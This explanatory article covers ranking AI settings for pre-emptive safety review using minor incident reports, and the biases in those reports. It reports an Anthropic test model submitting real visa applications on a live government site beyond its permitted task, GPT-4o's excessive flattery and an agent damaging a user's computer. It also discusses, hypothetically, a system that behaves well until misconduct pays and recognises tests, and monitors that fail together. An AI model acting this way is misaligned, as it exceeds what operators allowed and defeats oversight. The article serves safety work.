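# Using minor AI incident reports to decide what to review for safety, and the biases in those reports

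## What minor AI incident reports are and what they can decide

A minor AI incident report is a record of an event in which an AI system did slight harm, came close to doing harm, or went beyond what its operators had permitted. Developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use, usually have many more of these reports than reports of serious failures. A safety team can compare the reports by time, place and task to choose settings for a pre-emptive safety review, which is a close examination of a setting before anything serious has happened there. Most of the methods come from reliability engineering, which models when and where equipment fails so that engineers can prevent the failures. The main difficulty is that many incidents are never reported, and those that are reported are not a representative sample.

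Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a 2026 case in which the US developer Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model looked for a substitute, found the real form on the State Department's public website and used that instead. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems.

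An engineer can deal with one report like this by repairing the practice copy, blocking the live site and writing down what happened. The problem is harder for a reviewer who has a hundred such reports from different models and tasks, but time to examine only one or two settings properly. Reading the reports in the order they arrived would use up that time without helping the reviewer work out where the next failure is likely to be.

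### The terms, and two borderline cases

An incident, in the broad sense used here, is an event in which an AI system caused harm, could have caused it, or acted outside its permissions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) places such events at the end of a sequence. The sequence starts with a hazard, a condition of the system that could contribute to harm. When the hazard meets the outside world, the result is what the paper calls a situation, and an event may follow, with or without harm. In the visa case, the hazard was that the model could reach the live web and would look for a substitute when its assigned page failed. The broken practice page created the situation.

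A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, because a safeguard, a person or luck prevented it. Minor incidents include near misses and incidents that caused little harm. A serious incident is one that caused grave harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Some minor incidents, called precursors, are more useful than others for predicting serious ones. A precursor shares a cause with a possible serious incident, and only some further failures were missing for the serious one to happen. The visa episode is a plausible precursor, because the model's habit of finding a substitute would have cost somebody money if the form had been a payment order that took effect on submission. A misspelt name in a summary is probably not a precursor.

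Exposure is the number of opportunities for an incident. For AI systems, the most convenient unit is the run, which is one execution of a system on one task from instruction to end.

Published definitions part ways over harm that never happened. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts near harm as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does not: Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, reserve "AI incident" for actual harm and put near misses under "AI hazard". (The OECD's hazard can therefore be an event, whereas Wei and Heim's is a condition.)

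Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice and persuades a victim to transfer money, but a bank employee steps in before any money is lost. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) classifies this as an incident, provided that someone has documented the chain of events and the intervention. The OECD definition classifies it as a hazard, because it would have become an incident only once the money was lost.

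If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, Atherton and McGregor usually don't count the event as near harm. They require an outside factor to have prevented the harm, and a built-in safeguard that works as designed is not one. The OECD definition doesn't require an outside factor. It covers events that could plausibly have led to harm, so the robot's shutdown can qualify as a hazard.

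The archive's rule is sensible for a collection of public harms, which would otherwise fill up with reports of machines that worked. But it would discard evidence that is useful for choosing what to review. If one safeguard stops the same robot forty times a month, that safeguard is the only thing preventing an injury, and someone should find out how it might fail. A team that wants to act early needs both cases on file, along with failures during testing, which the archive also excludes by default.

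Legal definitions are mostly narrower still. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU AI Act, like the OECD, limits the term to harm that has occurred. Even an archive that accepts near misses may hold few of them. Annotators at the AI Incident Database classified 100 entries under an early scheme and found that 41 involved actual harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

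### Who reports, and what each can see

Staff who build, test and operate a system know what it was supposed to do, which permissions it had, and whether a colleague stepped in at the last moment. They are therefore the best source on near misses where someone intervened by hand. But they can report only what they notice, and modern systems produce so many runs that nobody reads most of them.

Automated monitors can handle the volume of runs. A monitor is software, often itself a model, that scans runs and flags suspected incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe providers layering quick filters that run while the model is working, slower classifiers for whatever the filters flag, and periodic sweeps through stored logs. Monitors mainly find the kinds of trouble their designers anticipated, and people must sort the true alerts from the false. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and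 colleagues (2025) of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which humans rather than monitors had reported 38.3% of the incidents. That share may not carry over to agents overstepping their permissions, which is a different problem from faults in a cloud service, but it still counts against relying on monitors alone.

Users see what happens after an output leaves the developer's systems, such as an error in a patient's notes or an account that a bank froze for no reason. Some effects are spread so thinly that only the people affected could report them. But users often cannot tell that anything went wrong. ECRI (2026), a patient-safety organisation, asked 124 people, mostly quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders, whether they had come across an incorrect or misleading AI output in the past year. 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. If safety specialists are that uncertain,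 ordinary users will miss many errors.

Public databases cover the widest range of incidents, but in the least detail. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The OECD acknowledges that the result is probably a subset of what happens worldwide. The subset leans towards events that interest journalists. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that "an agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published". News stories also rarely include the number of runs behind an event, so an analyst can count incidents but can't calculate how often they occur per run.

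Each source misses different incidents, so combining sources finds more of them. Wei and Heim give the example of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One study estimated that 91% of these collisions were reported to the US regulator's systems. Most of the reports came from one system, but at least ten others contributed. Wei and Heim think knowledge of AI incidents may be similarly scattered among developers, deployers and the people affected.

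### Why count minor incidents at all

Serious incidents are too rare for a developer to rank settings by danger by counting the incidents in each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs AI agents for three months in two settings: 60,000 runs of coding in a sandbox (a closed test environment) and 8,000 runs of research on the live web. Each combination of place and task is a cell. Suppose also that web research is five times as dangerous per run, with one serious incident in 200,000 runs against one in a million for coding. In about nine quarters out of ten, the developer will record no serious incident in either cell. At 8,000 runs a quarter, the first serious incident in web research would take more than six years on average, and the developer would have replaced the models several times by then.

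Minor incidents can produce enough reports to compare types of work after one quarter. Suppose 60 of the quarter's hundred reports come from coding and 40 from web research. Coding has more reports, but its rate is 1 per 1,000 runs, compared with 5 per 1,000 for web research. If incidents happen independently, chance typically moves a count of 40 by about six in either direction (the square root of the count), which is far too little to explain a fivefold gap. The developer can therefore conclude that the two types of work have different report rates. It takes further argument to show that they differ in their rate of incidents or in danger.

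Aviation safety offices already reason this way. The Air Charter Safety Foundation treats voluntary reports of near misses as a leading indicator, meaning one that changes before the number of accidents does. It regards its two most common categories, altitude deviations and aircraft passing too close to each other, as statistically reliable because they receive hundreds of reports a year. Large numbers make a count steadier, but they don't correct for incidents that nobody reported, so the count can still be consistently wrong.

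Ranking settings is different from investigating an incident. An investigation reconstructs the causes of one event and can be worth doing for a single case. A count can suggest that web research deserves attention, but it doesn't show why the model submits forms it should leave alone. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that the current rules do not reliably get AI incidents reported or independently investigated, and better counting would not fix that.

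Certifying a system as safe also differs from ranking, because an assessor must show that the system's risk falls below some acceptable level. A ranking only puts settings in order, so the lowest-ranked setting may still be too dangerous to operate. A setting may also have no reports because nobody is watching it.

### From a mountaintop in Virginia to AI

The idea of learning from near misses across an industry owes much to the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The plane hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Investigators then learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same spot six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. United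 had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US aviation regulator started a reporting programme in May 1975. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running its successor, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts over 2.3 million reports since then, from which staff have issued over 8,150 safety alerts. That is roughly one alert for every 280 reports, so most of the work is sifting. NASA credits the system with contributing to several lasting changes in cockpit practice, but concedes that the number of accidents it prevented cannot be known. The founding story is also limited, because it matches a crash with the near miss that preceded it and leaves out the near misses of 1974 that no crash followed.

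In 2023 Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed the same for AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He argued that existing catalogues could not prevent harm because they relied on media reports of it. He wanted developers and deployers to have incentives to share near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system modelled on aviation's.

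Three years later, AI has parts of such a system. In March 2025 the OECD published a common format for reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. In August 2026 a group of over 120 technology organisations published a draft plan for confidentially exchanging reports of AI security incidents and near misses, and ECRI opened its confidential channel to reports of AI errors and near misses in patient care. Hoefer reports that in October, after a series of incidents at the large laboratories, a White House task force began designing a process for developers to flag incidents to federal officials.

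In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss surveillance for AI comparable to that in mature high-risk industries. Much of the attention has gone to a few large developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models, which anyone can download and run, and agents already in use need independent incident reporting just as urgently. For now, an organisation that wants to use minor incidents to decide what to review must therefore work mostly from its own records.

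### From a pile of reports to a review

The work goes in a fixed order, because an error at one step spoils the steps after it.

1. Check the premise that minor incidents in the system at hand share causes with serious ones. The accident triangle, an old picture from industrial safety with many small mishaps at its base and one grave accident at its tip, does not establish this for any particular system.
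2. Record each incident with its time, place and task, and record the exposure alongside it. Without the 60,000 and the 8,000 runs, coding would have looked like the greater worry.
3. Look for clusters, meaning more incidents in a period or cell than its exposure and chance would explain.
4. Allow for missing reports. Reporting probability is the share of incidents of a given kind that end up in the records. Suppose that it is one in ten for coding, where the developer relies on busy staff, and one in two for web research, where a monitor scans every run. The 60 reports then stand for 600 incidents and the 40 for 80, which comes to 10 per 1,000 runs in both cells. The fivefold gap has disappeared.
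5. Choose what to review, weighing the corrected rates against how bad a failure could be in each setting and how many hours a review would take.
6. Review the chosen setting. Reviewers read transcripts (the stored records of what a model read, wrote and did in a run), test the safeguards and try to provoke the failure that they fear.
7. Check the result by also reviewing a few settings that ranked low. If those turn out to have as many weaknesses as the settings at the top, the ranking is not finding the weak points, and the team should go back to the premise and the records before it spends more hours on the list.

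## Whether minor incidents foretell serious ones

Using minor incidents to choose what to review works only if they are related to serious ones. Safety engineers have argued about that relationship since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, an insurance company employee, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich estimated from insurance claims that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause a minor injury and one disables someone. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the disabling injury at the top. Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, later analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies. His triangle had four layers: one serious injury, 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no visible harm.

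In 1931, Heinrich made two claims about the triangle. The first is that minor and serious incidents occur in a fixed ratio, so a company that halves its minor incidents will also halve its serious ones. The second, known as the common cause hypothesis, is that minor and serious incidents have the same causes. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, argues that researchers have confused the two claims ever since.

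Minor and serious incidents can occur in a steady ratio even if preventing the minor ones doesn't prevent the serious ones, and preventing minor ones can help even if the ratio varies. Suppose a company's AI agents often misspell names and, very rarely, wipe a database. Both kinds of incident rise with the number of runs, so the ratio between them may stay the same for years, but fixing the misspellings won't stop agents from wiping databases.

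One of Wright's railway examples shows the opposite case. Cars and trains nearly collide at level crossings because a driver tries to beat the train, falls asleep or gets no warning from a broken light. Whether anyone dies depends on other things, such as the train's speed and the car's weight. If the railway company runs faster trains, the ratio of deaths to narrow escapes will change even if drivers take the same risks.

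A team choosing what to review needs only the claim about causes. It can find out why drivers end up in front of trains, and at which crossings, without knowing how many near misses there are for each death.

### Why the ratio does not hold

The ratio of minor to serious incidents varies widely between collections of accidents. One estimate, based on West German accident records, is 70,000 near accidents for every fatal one. In confined spaces such as tanks, there are about 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death, compared with 29 in Heinrich's ratio. Wright points out that an average over many industries may not be accurate for any of them.

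The ratio also changes over time. In the posthumous 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, his co-authors Petersen and Roos rejected the common cause hypothesis. The edition cites national figures in which the frequency of US accidents fell by 80% over 40 years, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. An accident at the end of the period was therefore about 1.65 times as likely to result in death or permanent total disability. Wright replies that both rates fell a long way, which suggests a link between them. But the two declines don't show that one caused the other, since better medicine or a move from factories to offices could lower both rates.

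More recent US figures seem to fit the fixed ratio less well. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that recordable incidents fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, while deaths at work reached an eight-year high of 5,190. But the number of deaths can rise simply because more people have jobs. The death rate is a fairer comparison, and it stayed between 3.3 and 3.6 per 100,000 full-time workers from 2011 to 2017.

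A company can therefore reduce its minor incidents without reducing its serious ones. Wright describes an analysis by Tinline and a co-author that found little or no correlation between injuries that kept staff off work and leaks of dangerous substances. At a Dutch chemical plant, the safety researcher Andrew Hale found that almost all such injuries happened while people were doing things like walking around the site or using the stairs. Handrails would have improved the plant's injury figures without making its pipes less likely to leak.

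Wright objects that studies like these compare how often incidents happen, so they can't test whether the incidents have the same causes. She makes the same objection to other figures in the 1980 edition, in which handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities, while electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary total disabilities. She argues that "handling materials" is an activity, and that the cause is whatever went wrong during it.

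She is right about what would count as a test of the hypothesis, but the figures still matter to someone deciding where to send inspectors. A factory that sent inspectors wherever minor injuries were most common would have had them watching people lift boxes and rarely looking at the wiring.

Hale proposes drawing a separate triangle for each type of event, with stumbles in one and leaks in another. He expects serious accidents to share causes only with near misses that could have become serious. Some companies start with serious cases instead. ISHN's *Preventing death on the job* describes a task force whose members contributed more than 70 fatal and near-fatal cases so it could look for their root causes. An AI developer that has had no serious incidents can't do this with its own records, and has to judge which of its minor incidents could have become serious.

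### Tests of whether the causes are the same

Heinrich's own evidence for shared causes was weak. He classified 50,000 accidents, apparently by himself, and gave each a single cause. Nobody checked whether another person would have classified them the same way.

Several later tests compared the wrong things. Lozada-Larsen and Laughery, for example, compared the activities that preceded 6,435 minor injuries and 408 major ones at a Shell site in Texas, and found them much the same. Assembling or dismantling equipment preceded 28% of the minor injuries and 29% of the major ones. These figures show what workers were doing before they were injured, but not what went wrong.

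Kaplan, Battles and Mercer compared causes in 371 reported errors in blood transfusion. They found no significant difference between near misses and actual events when the outcome was serious or could have been, but they did find one among events with no ill effects. This fits Hale's view that dangerous near misses are the ones to study. However, they counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 1,000 times. This strict threshold, which usually guards against rash conclusions, made their hypothesis easier to support because the hypothesis was that there was no difference.

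Wright ran her own test on 240 incidents at one UK railway company. Seventeen had killed or injured someone, 25 had damaged property and 198 were near misses. The incidents yielded 750 causes of 21 types, ranging from lapses of attention to poor procedures. She compared each type's share of the causes across the three levels of harm. Eighteen types showed no significant difference, and the exceptions were training, procedures and what she calls knowledge-based errors. Wright considered this qualified support for the idea that minor and serious incidents share causes. She and Tjerk van der Schaaf published an article on the test in 2004.

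A test with only 17 cases of death or injury can easily miss a real difference, so the support is only qualified. Wright also sorted the causes into four broad groups. One group, which covers training, maintenance and communication between managers and staff, made up about 13% of the causes of deaths and injuries but under 6% of the causes of near misses. Technical causes showed the reverse pattern, at about 5% and 14%. Each difference would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, but Wright was testing four groups, so she used a threshold of 1.25%, which neither difference met. Statisticians recommend this correction, but it also favours the hypothesis here because it makes real differences harder to detect.

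The incidents had not all received the same scrutiny either. Formal inquiries examined the deaths and injuries in depth, whereas many near misses reached Wright only as confidential reports from staff. That may be why she found an average of 4.6 causes for each incident with a death or injury and 2.9 for each near miss. It could also explain the gap in the group of causes that includes training, since investigators in a formal inquiry are more likely than a train driver to ask how managers trained people. AI developers will have the same problem if they fully analyze every serious incident but write only two lines about each near miss.

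*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) reports a clearer result from the Dutch railways. It covers only trains that had passed a signal at danger, and among these, the accidents and near misses had the same pattern of causes.

It makes sense that the hypothesis did better on a single type of event. A distracted driver can pass a red signal where the track layout keeps other trains away, and the railway will record no potential for harm. The same driver could be distracted in the same way at a busy junction, and the two incidents would differ mostly in where they happened.

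### Minor incidents and later deaths in mines

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, examined whether a workplace with more minor incidents in one year is more likely to have a death in the next. They used US government records of 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines have to report deaths and injuries, and also certain dangerous events even if nobody gets hurt, such as roof falls, explosions and fires that last more than 30 minutes. The records contained 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

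The results are odds ratios, so 1.10 means that each additional incident is associated with 10% higher odds of a death at that mine in the following year.

| Incident in the previous year | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after allowing for hours worked and the other incident types |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
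| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Dangerous event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent link between minor and serious incidents at mines comes from size. Large mines have more incidents of every kind because people work more total hours there. Once Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and for the other types of incident, most of the link disappeared, and the two categories of ordinary injury did not predict serious incidents. An AI developer that compares raw incident counts without adjusting for the number of runs would overstate the link in the same way.

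The dangerous events without injury still had a small effect. About three quarters of them were unplanned falls of the mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone standing in a different spot. Yorio and Moore speculate that these events have more in common with fatal accidents than many injuries do. Mines also only had to report events on a legal list of dangerous ones, which excluded trivial cases. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a company counted every small slip.

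Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio. They estimate that about 83 dangerous events would have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury, but they seem to have divided 6.63 by 0.08 to get this. Odds ratios multiply, so their results imply about 25 events, because 1.08 to the 25th power is close to 6.63. The figures in the last column give about 16. The order of the categories also depended on how they were defined. In the government's categories, injuries with lost days had less effect than injuries without them, but when Yorio and Moore grouped mines by the number of days lost, the odds of a death rose steadily with severity.

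They conclude that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths somewhat, though by an unknown amount. Their data don't quite establish this. A badly run mine may have more roof falls and more deaths for reasons the study didn't measure. The study also didn't follow mines that deliberately tried to reduce minor incidents, or compare the causes of minor and fatal accidents. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also reports that less severe incidents can predict deaths the following year, but it reconsiders the same mining study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

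The weaker finding is still useful for choosing what to review. A mine with many roof falls for its size is a sensible place to send an inspector, whether the falls share a cause with future deaths or are just a sign of poor management.

### Why near misses can reassure people

A near miss that shares causes with a disaster helps only if people treat it as a warning. They may instead take it as evidence that the system can cope.

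Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied US commercial airlines. Accidents had become so rare, with the risk of death down to 0.003 per 100 million passengers, that near misses were an obvious thing to learn from. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved their safety after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk.

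Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had led to accidents before. They looked less closely at planes that rolled on the runway when they should have been stationary, because that had not yet caused an accident. Madsen thinks airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, so other industries probably miss more.

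Dillon and Tinsley had earlier studied the same tendency in experiments. In one, people judged the manager of an unmanned space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but people rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one who failed. In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk.

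Both US space shuttle losses followed years of warnings of this kind. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After several flights, all of which landed safely, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rings. In January 1986 a seal failed in cold weather and Challenger broke up, killing its crew of seven. Foam insulation had also come off the fuel tank and hit shuttles on many flights, and managers came to see the damage as something to repair between missions. In 2003 foam that came off during launch made a hole in Columbia's wing, and its crew of seven died when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere.

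In *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), Madsen advises airlines to look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now accepts as normal because they happen so often. The O-ring and foam damage on NASA's shuttles fit that description. An AI team repeats NASA's mistake if it closes its fiftieth report of an agent using a tool it shouldn't have because the previous 49 incidents did no harm.

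Forty-nine harmless incidents are some evidence of safety, but less than people tend to think. The robot discussed earlier has a built-in safeguard that stops it forty times a month. If the safeguard failed 7% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of working forty times in a row. A month without failures therefore can't rule out a 7% failure rate, which would mean about three failures in the next forty stops. A year without failures lowers the rate that can't be ruled out to about 0.6%, but that would still mean about three failures in the following year's 480 stops. Whether three failures would be acceptable depends on how badly the robot could hurt someone.

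### Where the link holds for AI, and where it breaks

The railway and mining studies are about people and machinery, so they support only an analogy with AI. The analogy is strongest when the same disposition can appear in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations. One example is the habit of finding a substitute for a broken page, as in the visa case. Whether that habit caused harm would depend mostly on where it occurred, as with the distracted train driver.

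Minor incidents may predict serious ones better for AI than for people. Two train drivers have different habits, but a developer may run the same model thousands of times on different tasks, and whatever makes it work around a blocked page is present in every run. But models are also sensitive to their instructions and surroundings, so a model might take more care with a bank transfer than with a practice form.

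Unlike a railway, an AI developer can test whether a minor incident foretells a serious one. If a model worked around a blocked step, the developer can give it the same blocked step in a staged setting where the stakes look high and see whether it does so again.

Minor incidents fail to foretell serious ones in at least three cases. One is when the serious failure requires a capability the system doesn't have yet. An agent that can't find a security flaw in its sandbox will never come close to escaping through one, so its records will contain no near misses of that type. Wei and Heim point out that new capabilities can emerge unexpectedly in a language model after deployment and create types of incident that nobody anticipated. Failed attempts can give some warning if the developer records them. Otherwise the developer needs to test each new model's capabilities directly, because the previous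 model's clean record doesn't show what the new one can do.

Another is a rare combination of faults. Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which holds that severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems. Suppose a serious failure needs three faults in the same run, and each occurs independently in one run in 100. All three will then coincide in one run in a million. In a quarter with 68,000 runs, each fault will occur about 680 times, and all three will most likely never coincide. Each of the three pairs will coincide about seven times, giving about 20 runs with two faults. If no fault does any harm by itself, staff may not report any of these cases. The 20 or so runs with two faults are the most useful to review, but a developer will find them only if it records faults that cause no harm.

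The hardest case is a system that behaves well until misconduct is worth the risk. A bookkeeper who plans to empty the company's main account won't cheat on his expenses, because if he were caught over forty dollars he would lose access to the account. His record will be perfect until the theft. An AI system could behave similarly if its aims conflicted with its operators' and it could tell when it was likely to get caught. It would produce fewer minor incidents than a clumsy but harmless system, so reviewers who relied on those incidents would focus on the wrong system.

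Reviewers can't use minor incident reports to distinguish a trustworthy system from one that behaves well only until misconduct seems profitable and safe, because both would have the same clean record. They can try to tell the two apart by staging such situations. But a system that recognises the test may behave well in it, so good behaviour there is only limited evidence that the system is trustworthy.

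### A test for a single incident

When a new report comes in, a reviewer can ask what else would have had to go wrong for the incident to become serious, and whether those further failures are more likely than usual when this kind of incident occurs.

A claim that a minor incident could have been serious should name the other failures required, because almost any incident could be serious if enough else went wrong. The railway reporting scheme that Wright worked with asked staff to rate the potential consequences of the incidents they reported, and they rated a third as potentially fatal. Wright suggests that staff may have exaggerated to get their reports taken seriously, or may have imagined every possible failure happening at once.

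Whether a minor incident foretells a serious one can depend on the setting. If a model misspells a name in a meeting summary, it's hard to think of a realistic series of failures that ends in grave harm. If it misspells a patient's name in a hospital system, the error could attach a prescription to the wrong person, and a single check by a nurse may be all that prevents an injury. The hospital should treat the misspelling as a precursor to serious harm, even though the mistake is the same in both settings.

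The risk can depend heavily on whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose an agent attempts unauthorised payments, which succeed only if an approval step and a monitor both miss them. Each safeguard misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, one attempt in 10,000 will succeed. But suppose the monitor misses half of the payments that get past the approval step, because most of them go through an old payment page that it covers badly. Then one attempt in 200 will succeed, which is 50 times as many. Both safeguards will still look reliable when the developer tests them separately.

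For the visa case to cause harm, at least two more things would have had to go wrong: the form taking effect as soon as the model submitted it, and nobody intervening in time. Whether a form takes effect immediately depends on the task, not on the model's workaround. But the workaround may affect the chance that someone intervenes. If a developer's checks cover only the practice copy, they won't catch what a model does outside it. A reviewer who finds such a gap has good reason to examine other tasks with the same checks.

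A report deserves the most attention when only one or two more failures would have made the incident serious, or when the incident itself makes those failures more likely. The team can score how likely those failures are when it decides what to review. If an incident would have become serious only after a long series of unrelated failures, the report can go to whoever fixes ordinary bugs.

Sorting the reports like this can change a ranking. In the invented quarter with 60 reports from coding and 40 from web research, web research had five times as many reports per run. Suppose 24 of the coding reports and 8 of the web-research ones are precursors. That is 0.4 precursors per 1,000 runs for coding and 1 per 1,000 for web research, so the gap shrinks from five times to two and a half times. The new comparison is more relevant to serious incidents but less certain, because chance typically moves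 a count of eight by about three in either direction.

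## Recording incidents so that time, place and task can be compared

A railway inspector can look up where and when a near miss happened and what the train was doing. An AI developer first has to decide what the equivalent facts are, because thousands of copies of the same model can run at once, someone may have changed the model since last week, and the location of its servers rarely matters.

### What the three dimensions mean for software

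A developer needs at least three dates for each incident: when it occurred, when a person or monitor detected it, and when the report was recorded. A team that has only the report date can mistake its own review schedule for a pattern in when incidents occur. For example, if a monitor scans the stored logs every Friday, incidents will seem to cluster on Fridays. The gap between occurrence and detection can be long, as it was in some of the 2026 cases discussed later.

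An incident record needs the system's version as well as the date, because developers change their systems in steps, and one change can cause a sudden rise in incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives an example from May 2025, when someone modified the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok (the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation). Grok then began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A record with only the model's name would have missed the change, so the version has to cover the model, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.

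Several changes can also cause a problem together. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering, and the company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial by itself. The record should list everything that changed in the last update and give the update's date, so the team can work out how long the system had been running unchanged before the incident.

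For software, place means whatever the system can reach and alter, including its environment (such as a sandbox or a company's own code repositories), tools, permissions and network access. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer whose unintended changes left it unusable. In a sandbox, the same commands would have damaged only a disposable copy.

The record should describe the actual place, which may differ from the test plan. Filing the visa case under "practice form" would have put it in the wrong cell, because the model submitted the applications on the live web. The record should also list tools that the agent had but didn't use. Ezell and colleagues count unnecessary access as a possible cause of incidents, since an attacker who hijacks an agent can use all the access it has.

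The task includes what the user asked for, how long the work took and how much the system could do without a person's approval. The wording of the request can matter because a "concise summary" leaves more room for interpretation than a three-sentence one. Length matters because a run with 200 steps has more chances to go wrong than a run with five. Two tasks with the same incident rate per run can therefore have very different rates per step. Perset and colleagues provide a scale for autonomy, from systems that only support a human's decision to systems that act with no human in the loop.

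### The invented data used from here on

The remaining examples use one larger invented data set instead of the earlier figures. Over 84 days, a developer's agents make 400,000 runs, and its staff, users and monitors file 100 reports of minor incidents. The developer has merged duplicates, so each report covers a different run.

| Cell | Reports | Runs | Reports per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
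| Coding in an offline sandbox | 40 | 200,000 | 0.20 |
| Coding in internal repositories | 37 | 168,000 | 0.22 |
| Research on the live web | 18 | 30,000 | 0.60 |
| Form filling on the live web | 5 | 2,000 | 2.50 |
| All | 100 | 400,000 | 0.25 |

The report rate for coding barely differs between the two environments. On the live web, form filling has about four times the report rate of research, but it also needs permission to submit, so the task may not be the whole explanation. If the developer had recorded only the environment, it would have seen 23 reports in 32,000 runs on the live web, or 0.72 per 1,000, and would have had no reason to look at form filling in particular. The high rate for form filling is based on only five reports, though, so it still needs a test against chance.

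### A minimum record

The developer can make these comparisons if every report has the fields below. The example is one of the five form-filling reports.

| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | Which run was it, and where is the transcript? | 287,114 |
| Fault number | Which underlying fault caused it? | 31 |
| Occurred | When did it happen? | Day 60, 14:10 (known) |
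| Detected | When did a person or monitor first notice it? | Day 63 |
| Reported | When did the report enter the records? | Day 64 |
| System version | Which model, system prompt and scaffolding were running? | Build 118 |
| Last change | What did the developer last change, and when? | New system prompt, day 57 |
| Environment | Where was the agent working? | A supplier's public website |
| Tools and permissions | What could it do there? | Browser, with permission to submit |
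| Network access | What else could it reach? | Any public website |
| Task | What did the user ask for? | Fill in a registration form, but leave it as a draft |
| Length | How many steps did the run take? | 35 |
| Autonomy | Which actions needed a person's approval? | None |
| Behaviour | What did the agent observably do? | Submitted the form |
| Harm | What harm resulted? | None, because the supplier deleted the form |
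| Missing failures | What else had to go wrong for grave harm? | A form that commits the company to a large payment, and nobody to cancel it |
| Found by | Who or what noticed? | The supplier's clerk |

Software can copy the dates, version, tools and network access from the logs, which leaves people more time for the fields that need judgement. In the template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, so that nobody later mistakes a guess for a known date. Reporters also describe what the system did separately from what they think caused it. This is sensible because a reporter who has settled on a cause may leave out whatever doesn't fit.

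To calculate incident rates, the developer has to sort its uneventful runs into the same categories as its reports. If it can't tell from the logs which of the 400,000 runs involved a form with a payment field, it can use a separate category for such forms to describe incidents, but not to compare how often they happen.

Reporters should also fill in the record promptly, because transcripts may be deleted. Ezell and colleagues found that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a 30-day limit, a reviewer at the end of the 84 days couldn't reread any transcript from the first 54. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer in settings where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported one there yet.

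### How published formats compare

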